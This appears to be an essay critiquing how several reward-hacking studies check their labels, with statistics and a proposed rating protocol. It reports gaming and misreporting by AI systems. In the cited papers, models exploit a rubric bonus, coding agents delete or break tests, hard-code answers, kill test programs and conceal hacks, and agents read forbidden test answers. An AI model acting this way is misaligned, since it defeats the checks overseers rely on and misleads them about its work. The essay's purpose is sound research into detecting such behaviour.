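*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* is about image generators that learn from pairs of pictures. The researchers generated 64 pictures for each of 1,000 prompts, and text-reading software picked a winner and a loser by how well they showed the requested words. A standard training method called FlowDPO raised the text score from 0.59 to 0.70 but lowered three other automatic scores. The researchers designed a new method to avoid this damage.

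One paper compared its new method's pictures with those of rival methods on the first 30 prompts of a test set. One of its authors made all the judgments, comparing text accuracy and visual quality separately, with ties allowed. That author generally preferred the new method's pictures on visual quality and found them competitive on text accuracy.

The paper doesn't report whether the interface hid which method made each picture. An author might recognise the methods even if they were hidden, since FlowDPO's pictures are visibly worse. The paper's example pictures come from the first 20 prompts of its text-rendering test set. If the comparisons used the same set, the author may have seen many of the pictures before voting.

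Even an impartial judge could learn little from 30 prompts. Suppose the new method wins 18 of the 30 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 30) = 0.60 ± 0.175

or roughly 42% to 78%. The method might be worse than its rival or far better. It would need 21 wins to pass a two-sided 5% test against an even split, and a method with a true win rate of 60% would manage that in fewer than one test in five. Ties make the interval wider. With 10 ties and 12 wins in the other 20 comparisons, it runs from 39% to 81%.

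These intervals account only for chance in the choice of prompts. Three thousand prompts would measure this author's preferences very precisely, but not anyone else's. A sample of 30 can also miss a fault entirely. If 5% of pictures contain the fault, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 will.

### Two authors, then five

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created reward hacking on purpose. They trained a small language model on scores from an AI judge that followed a written marking scheme, or rubric, and added 0.5 to the score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

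The clean score is evidence of quality only if the AI judge scores fairly. To check this, two authors divided 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps between them and scored the model's responses using the same rubric. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper gives no figure for agreement between the two authors.

The 0.095 figure doesn't show whether the judge's scores are too high or too low. If the judge scores too high about as often as too low, its errors mostly cancel in an average over many responses. But if its scores become more inflated as training goes on, a flat clean score could hide a real decline. Averaging the signed errors separately for early and late steps would show which is happening. The extra reward from the planted feature is easier to measure, because the scores with and without the bonus contain the same error.

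The same paper also contains a much better human check. Five authors independently labelled 120 responses from four training runs, a third each from before, around and after the start of the hacking. After practising on separate examples, they scored the planted feature as absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the reward, the training step or one another's labels. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their labels differed by no more than one level.

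Wang, Hao and colleagues report this agreement in detail, but they don't report whether the labels rose at the point their software identified as the start of hacking. The researchers also knew which feature to look for, so their agreement shows that people can recognise a shortcut once someone has described it, which is easier than discovering it.

Automatic tests suggest why a preference vote alone might not be enough to detect reward hacking. After training on instruction-following tasks with the bonus for self-praise, the model scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, while a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers in pairs, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the other scored 8.5. The two-point lead may be noise, but the drop in instruction following did not show up in the pairwise test.

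### Outside annotators for code

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector to catch coding agents that cheat, for example by deleting a test that their program fails. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 attempts, and a simple rule labelled another 36,661 as honest because they had failed the visible tests and left the test file unchanged. One person, who was not an author, then audited 305 attempts, following written guidelines and without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. An AI model helped this annotator read the code, but the annotator made every final decision.

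The annotator's judgments matched the existing labels on whether there was a shortcut in 97.0% of cases. In two of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.4 had flagged a program as a shortcut when it always printed the same output, which happened to be correct for every input. Another two were borderline. In the other five, the agent had broken a test or changed its expected answer, and the annotator didn't count this as a shortcut. These five were about what counts as cheating, and adding raters can't settle that without a clearer definition.

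The annotator also confirmed all 30 of the rule's "honest" labels in the sample. This makes a high error rate unlikely, but if 3% of those labels were wrong, a sample of 30 would still have a 40% chance of containing no mistakes. In a larger check, the AI judge found 5 shortcuts among 901 attempts the rule had labeled honest, or about 0.6%. At that rate, a sample of 30 would contain none about 85% of the time.

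Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied whether agents copy cheating from one another's code. The main labels came from software, which counted a submission as a hack if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter version that those tricks couldn't get past. The researchers inspected 400 submissions labelled as hacks, covering two of the three tricks, and confirmed every one, so false alarms must be rare for those two. They report no similar inspection of submissions labelled clean, so the miss rate is unknown. They also mention that some models wrote the expected answers directly into their programs, which is not one of the three tricks.

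A separate human check covered what the agents wrote before submitting a hack. One blinded annotator read 150 randomly chosen episodes and decided whether the agent had acknowledged the hack, hidden it or presented it as legitimate. Claude Opus 4.8, the AI judge, gave the same label in 93.3% of cases. All 150 episodes came from one model, whose hacks the judge had labelled as a mixture of open and concealed. The judge labelled nearly all of two other models' hacks as concealed, but this check can't confirm those labels because it included no episodes from those models.

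Jiang and colleagues count a failed attempt to cheat as reward hacking, but Hu and colleagues count a submission only if it passes the ordinary tests. An agent that deletes one test and fails another would therefore count as reward hacking only in the first study, even if no rater in either study made a mistake.

### Agreement between AI judges

In *BAITBENCH*, agents build statistical models from tables of data containing a planted shortcut. The shortcut improves a public test score but doesn't work on hidden data. In one of the three tasks, a coin flip determines every answer, so no model can reliably score above 50% without using the shortcut.

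Two AI judges reviewed 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. On the coin-flip task, they agreed on 86.4%, but agreement was only 0.52 after correcting for chance. One judge reported hacking in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0%. Agents often read the test answers and used them to choose between candidate models, although they had been told not to use them. Reading the answers did not by itself count as hacking, so the judges had to decide whether the finished program contained the leak.

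A third AI judge, from a model family the study didn't test, agreed with the first two in 96.4% and 93.5% of cases. The researchers also say they validated the judges against human annotations. Agreement between the judges is useful evidence that the labels don't depend on one model's quirks. But the two original judges had the same instructions and evidence, including scores on the hidden data, so a mistake in the instructions could mislead both.

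### Standard and practice

The table compares the ITU's rules with the human checks in four of these papers. It leaves out *BAITBENCH* because AI judges supplied its main labels. "Audit" means the five-author check of 120 responses.

| | ITU rules | *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* | Wang, Hao and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | At least 15, none closely involved with the system | One author | Two authors; five in the audit | One outsider, with AI help | One person; link to authors not reported |
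| Screening | Eyesight and colour vision | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Training | Instructions, examples and practice | Written instructions | Rubric; practice examples in the audit | Written guidelines | Not reported |
| Viewing conditions | Set screen, lighting and distance | Prompt shown with images; screen not reported | Prompt and response in the audit; otherwise not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
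| Session length | Up to 30 minutes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Items repeated for the same rater | Some | None | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Known-fault checks | Items of known quality in crowdsourced tests | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for each average | Not reported | Average error and agreement, no intervals | Agreement, no interval | Agreement, no interval |

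The lack of known-fault checks is more serious than the lack of a colour-vision test, which isn't needed to read Python. Without known-fault checks, a reader can't tell how often the annotator would miss a subtle exploit. Session length could also matter. At just two minutes each, 305 coding attempts would take about ten hours to review, and if the annotator grew tired and missed cheating in the last hour, the results would look the same as if there had been none.

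Some of the studies described earlier did more to make their human judgments reliable, without using a laboratory. Wen and colleagues screened their raters and had an answer key for every judgment, Stiennon and colleagues checked whether raters' standards drifted, and *BenchShield* had three people review each run.

### When one person may be enough

Small panels are defensible because some exploits are obvious to anyone who can read the material. For example, one trick in Hu and colleagues' study is a command that ends the test program before it checks anything. Fifteen programmers would judge this no better than one would, and the stricter test settles most cases without any programmers.

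Some labels are matters of fact that software can check directly. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* includes a toy problem in which the correct outputs are points on a curved surface defined by a formula. One version of FlowDPO moved 92% of its points into the preferred region, but none of them were still on the surface. A computer checked all 10,000 points, so human judgments could not have improved the measurement.

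People who can judge difficult outputs are also scarce. One person would need about 11,400 hours to label the 136,900 attempts that GPT-5.4 labelled for Jiang and colleagues, at five minutes each. It makes sense to have an AI model label them all and a person check a few hundred.

These arguments work for recognising a fault that the researchers have already described. They are much weaker for preferences, which differ between people, and for exploits that nobody has identified. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* uses prompts with text because reward hacking is easier to see there. It says that people would hardly notice the drift with PickScore, which rewards the quality of the whole picture. One author may be enough to spot the damage on prompts with text, but detecting the drift with PickScore needs a more sensitive test.

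Studies should also measure whether an exploit is obvious, since it may look obvious to the researcher who spent a month finding it but not to others. Showing ten examples to five outsiders would be a quick test.

### Which image rules work for text and code

Most of the ITU's rules about people and procedure apply directly to judging coding agents. Someone who built a coding agent knows where it cheats and wants it to succeed, so their judgment may be biased, as a video codec designer's would be. Practice examples, random order and breaks are as useful for reading as for viewing. The rule about "critical" scenes also applies, because a coding test that gives the agent no opportunity to cheat can't show whether it would.

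The physical rules need substitutes. Instead of an eye test, raters of code could find a bug in a short program, and raters of translations could take a language test. Access to evidence takes the place of screen brightness and viewing distance, since raters who see only the first hundred lines of a log will miss an exploit that comes later. Researchers should report which files, sources and tools the raters had, and ideally which ones they opened.

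Timing that works for video clips doesn't transfer well to coding transcripts. A rater can grade a clip in ten seconds, but might get through only a few of the transcripts in TRACE in a half-hour session. Half an hour may still be a sensible limit, but no experiment described here has tested it for reading code.

The rules for averaging scores and rejecting outliers transfer worst to reward-hacking studies. If 14 people say that a legal citation is genuine and one finds that the case doesn't exist, the researchers should look up the case instead of averaging the answers. Similarly, if one person notices a sixth finger on a hand in a picture, the researchers should check the picture. Averaging is still useful for differences in taste.

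### A minimal protocol

A developer could follow these steps to compare a model before and after training and find out whether it has learned any exploits.

1. Define reward hacking in writing before looking at the results, and say whether failed attempts count. Otherwise two careful people may give opposite labels to the same attempt.

2. Draw one random sample of outputs and a second, separate sample of difficult or suspicious ones. The random sample shows how common an exploit is. The other is more likely to turn up new exploits, but its rates don't apply to ordinary use.

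3. Pair each new output with one that the original model produced from the same prompt. If both outputs come from trained models, an exploit they share will cancel out of the vote.

4. Recruit at least 15 people from outside the project for preference votes, since tastes differ. To check for faults, have two qualified outsiders examine each output independently and investigate anything that either of them flags. Requiring both to agree would throw away faults that only one person noticed.

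5. Hide which model produced each output, shuffle the order, and put each model on the left equally often. This reduces the effects of loyalty, fatigue and a preference for one side.

6. Give the people checking for faults everything they need, such as full-size pictures, source documents or the log of a run. Include the tools to use them, because a rater can't report a fault that the interface hides.

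7. Train the fault-checkers on examples, then mix planted faults and known clean items into their work. The planted faults should be as subtle as the ones the study is meant to find. With 40 of them, a measured detection rate of 70% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Rare faults are easier to miss, so report how often the planted ones appeared.

8. Let the voters choose before anyone mentions faults. Naming a fault changes how much people care about it, so a warning beforehand would no longer measure ordinary preference. The same voters can then say whether anything seemed wrong, and whether both outputs were unacceptable.

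9. Keep sessions to about half an hour, and put some planted faults and repeated items near the beginning and end. If detection falls or people start contradicting themselves, the developer can shorten the sessions.

10. Publish the exact questions, the number of wins, losses and ties, the rates of misses and false alarms, and the disagreements. Calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing both the people and the prompts at random, because votes from the same person aren't fully independent.

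Voting takes little time. If 15 people each judge 30 different pairs at a minute per pair, they produce 450 votes in seven and a half hours of work. A win rate of 60% would then be uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way, or nearly 6 if any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.02. Checking 60 coding transcripts takes longer, about 20 hours of work if two people each spend ten minutes on every transcript. For comparison, the new image generator in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* took about 690 GPU-hours to train.
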